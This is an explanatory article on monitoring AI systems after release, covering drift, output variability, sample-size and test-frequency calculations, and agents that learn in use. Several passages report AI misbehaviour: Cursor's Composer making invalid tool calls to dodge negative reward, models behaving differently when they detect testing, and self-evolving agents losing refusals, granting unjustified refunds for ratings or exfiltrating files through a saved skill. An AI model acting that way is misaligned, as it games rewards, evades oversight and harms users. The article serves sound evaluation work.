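# Continuous testing of AI systems that change after release, and the roles of automated checks and human judgement

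## How AI systems change after release, and why one test is not enough

Continuous testing of an AI system means measuring its behaviour repeatedly after release to check whether it still works as well as it did when it was approved. The system usually includes written instructions, stored data, software tools and servers as well as a model, and a change in any of these can alter what users receive. Software teams monitored live programs long before modern AI, but AI makes the job harder, partly because the correct output is often expensive to establish and partly because many models respond differently to the same input. Testers look for drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy, whatever its cause.

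### Four sources of change

A released system can drift because it learns, its maker or provider alters it, its inputs change, or the correct answers change.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, keeps retraining its coding model after release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from live use and turns users' reactions into a training signal. It uses this signal to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Before releasing the new version, the company checks it for regressions, which are drops in quality caused by a change to the system. The cycle takes about five hours, so a customer may use several versions in one day.

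An AI system can learn without new weights. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, says that the model writes notes from a user's corrections and the software loads them at the start of every conversation. In other systems, agents edit their own instructions. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes a code-review agent at the software company Warp that works from an instruction file. Another agent reads people's comments on the reviews and proposes small edits to that file, and a person must approve the edits. Segner contrasts such files, which change only when someone decides to change them, with memory, which the agent keeps rewriting as it works.

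Makers and providers also alter systems that do not learn. Many organisations use a third-party model over a network, and the provider that runs it can change the weights, settings, hardware or system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may switch to a new version without telling users or changing the model's name. Performance can differ even when the weights are identical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the same openly published models have performed differently at different providers. Differences in serving software, prompt templates and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, would explain this.

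A change in inputs can do as much damage even when the model stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. It describes a breast-screening evaluation in which a software update to the mammography scanner subtly altered the images. The AI model had not changed, but the rate at which women were called back for further examination tripled.

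Finally, the correct answer can change. When a guideline revises the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes, the correct diagnosis changes for some patients even though their test results are the same. Rotalinti and colleagues give a similar example from medical records. Hospitals that moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases adopted different definitions of some conditions, so a model built on the old codes may give different results at those hospitals.

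### Data drift and concept drift

Statisticians write X for an input and Y for its correct answer. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a particular input. Data drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Rotalinti and colleagues classify the scanner update as a change in P(X) and the revised diagnostic criteria as a change in P(Y|X).

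These definitions match those in *Time to Retrain?* (2024) and *Frouros* (2022), but usage varies enough to cause misunderstanding. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), which covers both kinds. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only where the inputs stay the same. It also separates out label shift, a change in how common each answer is, such as the winter rise in flu. Readers of a monitoring report should therefore check which quantity the monitor measures. *Time to Retrain?* points out that many methods presented as detecting concept drift monitor only the inputs. These methods will miss a revised diagnostic threshold if the patients look the same as before.

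A little arithmetic shows how a fixed model can get worse. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and hard cases make up 20% of its traffic. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%.

If hard cases rise to 60% of traffic, the same model scores

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%.

An AI system's error rate can double while its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same, if harder cases become more common. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) credits Tsymbal with the point that accuracy on a type of case may matter more when that type becomes more frequent.

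The overall figure can also hide a decline. With the original mix of traffic, a fall from 70% to 60% on hard cases lowers the overall figure only from 90% to 88%. Dolin and colleagues warn about this in medicine, where the hard cases may all come from one group of patients.

Concept drift can do just as much harm. Suppose a model answers yes or no and is right 90% of the time. A new rule then reverses the correct answer for a tenth of the cases the model got right and a tenth of those it got wrong. The model is now right in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of cases, even though the inputs have not changed.

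### Why a test result lapses

A test result is evidence about one version of a system, in one setting, on one mix of inputs. The 90% in the example was correct while one case in five was hard, but stopped being correct when that proportion changed. Similarly, a result that a customer obtained before the provider replaced the weights is evidence only about the old version. Someone may have good reason to think a particular change is harmless, but they need evidence other than the old result to support that view.

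Tests before release also miss much of what happens in real use because they mostly take place in controlled environments, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Yet only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited by Dolin and colleagues.

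The argument so far shows that test results go out of date, but not how fast, or whether renewing them is worth the money. For example, a company might run a model with fixed weights on its own computers to sort one standard form into folders, where staff notice and correct every mistake. Monthly tests with expert checkers could easily cost more than the errors they prevent. Participants in NIST's workshops raised cost repeatedly, and some asked at what point an AI feature is too marginal to need monitoring at all. Where no law dictates how much to test, a sensible budget depends on how likely a change is to go unnoticed and how much harm it would do before someone notices it. A stable, low-stakes system may need only an occasional spot check, or nothing. But the company needs some evidence that the system is stable, because even if it owns the computers and freezes the weights, it can't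 control what arrives as input or what counts as correct.

### Baselines, tests and false alarms

To detect a change, testers need a baseline, which is a record of earlier behaviour to compare with later behaviour. To measure accuracy, they also need ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system, such as a biopsy result for a mammogram. Dolin and colleagues stress that after release these answers are often late, expensive or never available.

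Suppose a system's baseline accuracy is 90%. This month the testers check 100 fresh cases and find 16 errors, where they expected about 10. The system may have got worse, or the sample may have included more difficult cases than usual by chance. The testers can use a hypothesis test to weigh these explanations. They assume that nothing has changed, which is called the null hypothesis, and calculate how often chance alone would give a result at least this bad. That frequency is the p-value. Here it is about 4%, meaning that a system that was still 90% accurate would make 16 or more errors in about 4% of such samples, if the baseline is exact and the cases are independent. Many fields treat a p-value below 5% as a signal.

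The 4% is not the probability that the system is unchanged. That probability also depends on how likely a change was beforehand, for instance on whether the provider had just announced an update.

If the team's rule is to investigate whenever it finds 16 or more errors in 100, about 4% of tests on an unchanged system will produce a false alarm, a signal of change when none has occurred. The team also needs to know the rule's power, the probability that it signals a change of a given size when that change has occurred. The rule detects a fall in accuracy to 80% about 87% of the time, but it detects a fall to 85% only about 43% of the time, so a small test that signals no change is weak evidence that accuracy has not fallen.

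Dolin and colleagues propose running two kinds of test. The first checks for any change in the data. The second checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance, τ, that the user sets in advance. The null hypothesis of the second test is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance now. The tolerance is needed because a very large sample can reveal differences too small to matter. Their proposal covers models that predict or diagnose, but not language models, whose outputs vary even when the system and the question stay the same.

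### Why language models give varying outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A token with score z at temperature T has probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

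In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an imaginary customer-support agent with four possible next tokens. At temperature 1, it has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking for clarification and a 2% chance of denying the request. The chance of looking up the order rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. The same complaint can therefore lead to different actions on different days, even if the system hasn't changed.

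A model's answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

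The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A difference in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, and the texts may differ from that point on. When the lab used routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

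That consistency makes the software slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own serving software, against 61.5% for the lab's original version. Customers of a third-party model usually cannot turn on such a setting. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as large enough to invalidate benchmark evaluations that ignore it, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of graphics processors can also change a reasoning model's accuracy.

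Agents, which use software tools as well as write text, vary for additional reasons. Hydari and Iqbal point to retrieved documents, stored memory, live databases and websites, all of which can change even when the random seed is fixed.

One changed answer is poor evidence that the model has changed. Change detection therefore requires testers to ask the same question several times, record the spread of answers as part of the baseline, and later check whether new answers follow a different distribution.

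### The state of practice according to NIST

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is a broad survey of how organisations monitor released systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of the NIST AI Consortium. The report puts total attendance at over 250, although the figures it lists for the separate events (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted participants' statements by theme. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

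- functionality, whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational, whether its infrastructure provides consistent service
- human factors, the quality and transparency of its interactions with people
- security, its exposure to attack and misuse
- compliance, its adherence to laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts, its wider downstream effects, including whether it promotes human flourishing

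Drift falls under functionality, where participants had more trouble finding good ways to measure than deciding what to measure. They complained of missing baselines and a lack of reliable ground truth.

Rao and colleagues conclude that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" are still at an early stage. They relied on expert opinion and published papers, with a cutoff of June 2025, and did not test any monitoring methods themselves. They also acknowledge that research outside AI may already contain useful methods that monitoring teams have overlooked.

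The report does not settle how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. Participants asked how to combine human annotation with AI judges, which are models that grade the outputs of other models. People may be unable to keep up with a system that serves many users at once, and employing them raises the cost. One participant also asked where the "Goldilocks" point lies between automated tests and people deliberately probing a system for faults, but the report does not identify it.

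## Choosing what to test, how large the sample must be and how often to repeat it

A team that plans to test a released system repeatedly has to choose the test material, how many items to use and how often to run the test. These choices limit each other. For example, a test that needs 3,000 expert-checked answers may be the right one, but few teams could afford to run it every week.

### Four kinds of test material

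A fixed set of questions with known answers is the easiest test to reuse, and software can often grade the answers. Because the questions and the grading stay the same, a change in score must come from the system or from chance. But the score measures accuracy only on those questions, and it won't change if users start asking about something new.

Short behavioural probes check whether a system refuses dangerous requests, returns its output in the right format or keeps a suitable tone. Software can check a format, but refusals and tone usually need a person or an AI judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built two sets of probes from 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question. Kaplan put every probe to the same unchanged model twice to measure how much the results vary by chance. On one set, the two scores typically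 differed by about 3 percentage points. That set could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always behaved well, but the shift had to be roughly 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more.

Probe results also depend on the system's settings. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model further on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model declined to do so about as often as a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, its rate of declining was 30 percentage points lower than the copy's. Kaplan used two small models and changed them deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates have this effect, but it is still a good reason to probe every setting users can reach.

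A random sample of live traffic shows how the system performs on the work it receives, including requests that nobody expected. But somebody must work out the correct answer to each sampled request, and reading the requests may invade users' privacy. Small samples also miss rare failures. If testers find no failures in 300 random cases, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

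Real use also matters because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that the internal activity of each differed detectably between test prompts and prompts from real use.

User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they can't give an error rate, because many users who meet a fault don't report it and some don't recognise it. One participant in the NIST workshops predicted that people would ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy, according to Rao and colleagues. Complaints may also rise simply because the system has more users. Reports are therefore most useful as leads. The team can try to reproduce each reported fault and, if it succeeds, add the case to its fixed set.

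### How fixed sets age

A fixed test set becomes less informative as real use moves away from it and some of its recorded answers go out of date. Developers can also make it less informative without cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that developers who keep trying to improve their scores on a benchmark, a standard public test, end up choosing methods that suit that benchmark in particular.

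A more direct problem is leakage, where test items enter a model's training data and the model can answer from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four openly published models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. An item counted as leaked only if a model then wrote out that item's complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, the Baidu model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The lower figure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

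The danger in repeating a test is that the new version of a model may have seen more of it than the old one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined two versions of the Kimi model on coding tasks whose grading rules were partly hidden. An AI judge found that the newer version stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and the older one on 1 of 63. Such recall could raise the newer version's score and hide a real decline.

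Private questions are safer than public ones, though a customer who sends them to a third-party model should check whether the provider may train on them. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication does not prove that a test set is free of leakage, partly because training data can contain the same material in other words. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes the risk that agents that can search the web will find public test questions and solutions during the test.

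Testers can look for memorised answers by changing the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may have been harder, so a drop alone does not prove memorisation. A much larger drop for a new version than for the old one on the same alterations would be stronger evidence.

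### Refreshing a set without breaking the comparison

If a team replaces all its test questions at once, it can't tell whether a lower score means a worse system or harder questions. Educational testers solve this problem by putting some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both the old and the new test, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes. Teams can also make the two tests' scores comparable by giving both tests to the same models, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does.

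A monitoring team can link an old test set to a new one by running both on a reference version, a frozen copy of the system kept for comparison. Suppose the reference version scores 80% on the old set and 74% on the new one, which makes the new set about 6 points harder. If the current version scores 73% on the new set, the team should compare that with 74%, not 80%. Both reference scores contain sampling error, so small differences may be due to chance. A customer of a third-party model may lose its reference version when the provider withdraws it, but the customer can instead link the two sets with an openly published model run on its own computers.

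Subtracting percentage points works less well near 0% or 100%, where scores have little room to move. The Rasch model avoids this by giving each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and setting the probability of a correct answer to

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses this model to build a reusable anchor set and then places newly written questions on the same difficulty scale.

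Anchor items have had the longest time to leak. If scores rise on them but not on the new questions, the team should suspect leakage and retire the anchor items. Replacing questions also costs money. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) calls repeated manual construction "prohibitively costly" and says that quality is hard to guarantee when construction is automated. A reasonable compromise is to replace perhaps a fifth of the questions each quarter with cases from live traffic that people have already checked.

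### How many items a test needs

Suppose a system has been 80% accurate and the team wants to detect a fall to 77%. Falls of about this size are easy to miss, and one company missed a 3% drop in its coding quality. The team accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, counting false signals of both rises and falls, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power).

If it tests the old and new versions on separate random samples, it can use a standard formula, which the statistical consultancy Select Statistics gives as

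n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here n is the number of items in each sample, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The constants come from the normal distribution: z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The result is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940.

The team needs about 2,940 items for each version, or 5,880 in all.

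It can do much better by giving both versions the same items. Suppose exactly one version is right on 10% of them. To produce a 3-point fall, the new version must lose 6.5% of the items and gain 3.5%. Connor published a formula for this case in 1987, which *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives as

n = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]² / δ²,

where d is the share of items on which the versions disagree in correctness and δ is the fall in accuracy. With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.03,

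n = [1.96 × √0.10 + 0.842 × √0.0991]² / 0.03² ≈ 870.

Pairing helps because it removes differences in difficulty between samples. With separate samples, the new version may score lower only because it happened to get harder questions. With the same questions, both versions face the same difficulty, and items that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, therefore uses only the disagreements. If b items went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, it calculates

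(b − c)² / (b + c)

and signals a change at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. With 870 items, the team would expect b to be about 57 and c about 30, which gives 8.4.

The saving depends on how often the versions disagree:

| Items on which exactly one version is right | Items needed to detect a fall from 80% to 77% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 260 |
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 33.8% | 2,950 |

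The share of items that only one version gets right can't be below 3%, the size of the fall in accuracy. It would be 33.8% if the two versions' errors were unrelated, and then pairing would save nothing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models in 40 pairings on a public leaderboard and found that paired tests typically needed a little under half as many items as unpaired tests. Two versions of one system probably share more errors than two unrelated models do, so pairing may save more.

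Random variation in a language model's answers raises the disagreement rate even when nothing has changed. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison in which two GPT models disagreed with their own previous answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Before choosing a sample size, a team should measure this rate by running the old version twice. It can then reduce the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), using ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference on a 198-question test from about 13 points to about 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

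These formulas assume that the items are independent and are a random sample of the work the team cares about. Several questions about one document are not independent. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the score, was three times larger after accounting for questions that shared a passage. Such a test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the simple formula implies.

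### What an average hides

A large fall in accuracy for a small group of users barely moves the overall score. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% for a group that sends 5% of the traffic, overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 78.5%. The 870-item paired test would contain about 44 items from that group and, if the two versions still disagree on about 10% of all items, would detect the fall only about 29% of the time.

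A model's overall score can stay the same even when one kind of behaviour gets worse. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, a model's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change after harmful training, but its score on one of them fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that behaviour and measured a fall of 12 points.

Testing each group separately solves the problem but requires many items. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with a separate sample for each version takes 295 items per version, according to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*. Ten groups would need 2,950 items per version, about as many as the team needed to detect a 3-point fall overall. Detecting a 3-point fall in every group would take about 29,400 items per version. Testing both versions on the same items reduces all these numbers.

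A random sample must also be large to include enough items from small groups. It would need about 5,900 items to include 295 from a group with 5% of the traffic. Drawing extra items from small groups reduces the total needed. The overall score should then weight each group by its share of traffic.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If a team tests ten groups independently at a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Setting the rate for each group at 0.5% lowers that chance to just under 5%, but each test then needs about 70% more items to detect the same fall in performance. Few teams can run tests that large for every group. They should decide in advance which few groups would suffer most from a failure, test those closely, and accept that they will detect only large falls elsewhere.

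### How often to test

There is no standard interval between tests. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues list the best frequency as an open question, but a simple calculation shows what the right frequency depends on.

Suppose a test costs c and a team runs it every T days. Harmful changes occur at random at a rate of r per day, and each does harm worth h per day until the team detects it. On average a change occurs halfway between two tests, so it goes undetected for T/2 days, plus the D days it takes to establish the ground truth. If the test never misses a change, the average cost per day is

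c/T + r × h × (T/2 + D).

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / (r × h)).

If a test costs $500, a harmful change occurs every 100 days on average, and each such change does $1,000 of harm a day until a test detects it, the best interval between tests is 10 days. Testing then costs $50 a day, and the harm done before the next test also averages $50 a day. If the daily harm were four times as great, the best interval would halve to 5 days.

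The delay D doesn't affect the best interval, but it can matter more than the interval. If correct answers take 14 days to arrive, that delay adds $140 a day to the cost in this example. The team would gain more by getting correct answers sooner than by testing more often. Meanwhile, it can use fixed questions and behaviour probes, which don't have to wait for new correct answers.

Real tests miss some changes. If each test has an independent 80% chance of detecting a change, the average wait before the test that detects it rises from half an interval to three-quarters, and the best interval in the example falls to about 8 days. However, repeated runs of the same fixed set of questions are not independent. If the set contains no questions of the kind that now fail, running it daily won't detect the failure. Frequent tests also cause more false alarms, about 18 a year for daily tests with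 a 5% false-alarm rate, unless the team adjusts for repeated testing.

Many teams can't put a price on the harm from a failure, especially when it could injure someone. They can instead set the longest time they are willing to leave a failure undetected. If that limit is 7 days and ground truth takes 3 days to obtain, they must test at least every 4 days, with enough items that each test is unlikely to miss the failure.

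### Scheduled and event-triggered tests

As well as testing on a schedule, a team can test after any event that makes a change likely, such as a new model version, an edited system prompt or a new group of users. If the old version is still available, the team can run both versions on the same items, which allows a smaller sample.

Event-triggered tests fail when nobody knows that an event has occurred. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. A customer who waited for a new model name before testing would have missed the change. Gradual changes in users' requests also produce no clear event to trigger a test.

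Scheduled tests can catch these changes, but with an average delay of half the interval between tests. Most teams that depend on a changing system therefore need both a small scheduled test and a larger paired test after each known change. For a system like Cursor's, which can change several times a day, the test after each change must also finish before the next version is ready and be cheap enough to run that often.

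## Testing each update of a system that learns

Every update to a system that learns after release should trigger a test. The difficulty of the test depends on what the update changes and how often updates arrive.

### Which systems learn after release

Some systems adjust their weights continuously from live use. Cursor, which described its five-hour cycle for Composer in early 2026, is the clearest public case. The company trains a smaller model, Tab, in a similar way. Tab suggests code as the user types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

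0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by showing it only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor is unusual. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts". According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models as of January 2026.

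Periodic retraining is slower, because the maker collects data for weeks or months, then trains and releases a new version. Factories need to retrain models this way when they introduce new products. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied maintenance models that had to cover 25 product configurations over five years at the engineering company Bosch. Some regulators have forbidden faster updates. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's medical regulator requires AI models in medical devices to stay locked while in use.

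Other systems keep their weights fixed and change the text that the model reads, as Claude Code does with its notes and Warp with its instruction file. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced another example in May, a scheduled process called dreaming that reads an agent's past sessions and reorganises its stored memory. Customers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Anthropic released dreaming as a research preview. The legal-software company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming. Changing the text is probably the most common form of learning after release, because it needs no training hardware. It is also easy to overlook, since the model's name and weights stay the same.

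### Forgetting

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so learning a new skill can damage an old one. Suppose engineers have a model that predicts failures in machine A, and they train it further using only data from machine B. Each training step changes the weights w to

w − η g_B,

where η is the size of the step and g_B is the gradient of the error on B, the direction in which that error rises fastest. Nothing in this formula refers to machine A. For a small step, the error on A changes by about −η (g_A · g_B), where g_A is the gradient of the error on A. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the error on A rises.

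Engineers can prevent this by retraining on all the old data as well, but factories like Bosch's produce too much sensor data to keep. Feuerriegel compared methods designed to preserve earlier performance with ordinary further training, separate models for each configuration and other alternatives. The preserving methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40%. The evidence comes from one company, but it is based on real maintenance records and includes costs.

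Later learning can also undo a model's safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this learning changes the same weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

Agents with fixed weights can forget too. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes an agent that stored written methods for solving mathematics problems in a library of limited size. When the library was full, the software deleted the least-used methods. As the problems moved from one branch of mathematics to the next, methods for earlier branches disappeared and the agent's algebra scores fell. Merging methods in a way that protected earlier abilities kept the scores steadier. Deleting by frequency of use is also risky in ordinary work, because an accounting agent may need its year-end procedure only once a year.

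A test for forgetting must include skills unrelated to the latest update. Recent live traffic is a poor source of test cases for these skills because it contains few of the tasks that users have temporarily stopped sending.

### Feedback loops

A system's outputs can shape the data it later learns from. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts how Perdomo and colleagues formalised one version of this problem in 2020 as performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome being predicted.

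Let θ be a model's weights and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when people use that model. Ordinary training treats the data as if they did not depend on θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

Here ℓ is the error on a case z, and E is the average over cases.

Suppose an app forecasts that a road will take p minutes, and higher forecasts lead more drivers to choose another route, so the actual time is 60 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60 minutes sends drivers elsewhere, and the trip takes 30. The company retrains the model to forecast 30, drivers return, and the trip takes 45. Further retraining gives trips of 37.5 and then 41.25 minutes, and the forecasts settle at 40, where the forecast and the actual time match. If drivers react more strongly, so that the actual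 time is 88 − 1.2p, the two still match at 40, but retraining never reaches that value. A forecast of 45 leads to a trip of 34 minutes, a forecast of 34 leads to one of 47.2, and the errors keep growing. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly, but its forecast becomes wrong when drivers respond to it.

A stable model may still be a bad one. If a lender charges more to people its model rates as risky, the higher payments may cause some of the defaults the model predicted, which would make its measured accuracy look good. In medicine, acting on a model's output may make the correct answer impossible to observe. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of a blood test for cancer whose results change what patients and doctors do next.

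Cursor found a different kind of loop, in which the behaviour of its model, Composer, determined which examples counted in training. Composer sometimes calls software tools, and the company originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The company noticed that the rate of edits had fallen steeply and changed the reward. A fixed set of coding questions might have missed the problem, because the model could still write good code.

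Testers can guard against such loops by tracking how often the system acts, refuses, asks a question or produces an error, as well as the quality of its answers. They also need some cases that the system cannot influence. Where it is safe and fair, a team can withhold the system's output from a small random group and see what happens without it. Testers must also keep test traffic out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass the tests.

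### Harmful input from users

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these were users' own words, which Tay repeated on request, so learning explains only part of what happened. The episode still showed how quickly strangers can exploit a system that uses their input in what it says publicly.

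An agent that stores skills may cause harm long after the harmful request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to add a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard way of working. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a new project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends out that person's files.

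Learning can weaken safeguards even if nobody attacks the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to give way to objections, including those from people without a legitimate purpose.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

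That scenario is hypothetical, but several research groups have measured similar effects in experiments. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

One experiment on memory used a coding agent based on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. The agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%.

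In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and that it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten queries is a small sample, but the logs support this explanation.

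Changes to weights reduced safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues let two 7-billion-parameter models train for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models set themselves, and safety scores fell gradually during training. Changes to workflow reduced safety more. After 20 rounds of automatic tuning for better code, an agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The tuned workflow generated three answers and combined them, and it tended to favour the most detailed one, which could also be the most harmful.

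The result for tools is weaker evidence about change over time. Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it on a second, riskier task. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. But a model that writes insecure tools would also have written them when it was first released.

The memory results might be due to prompt length, since stored experience makes the prompt longer and long prompts might weaken refusals whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let seven models accumulate experience from harmless tasks only, then measured how often each carried out harmful requests on three benchmarks. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons. On a test of web-browsing agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

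In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o reached 51% with stored experience but only 38% with extra instructions of the same length instead, so the content of the experience caused most of the rise. An agent can learn how to proceed from records of completed tasks, but rarely when to stop. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

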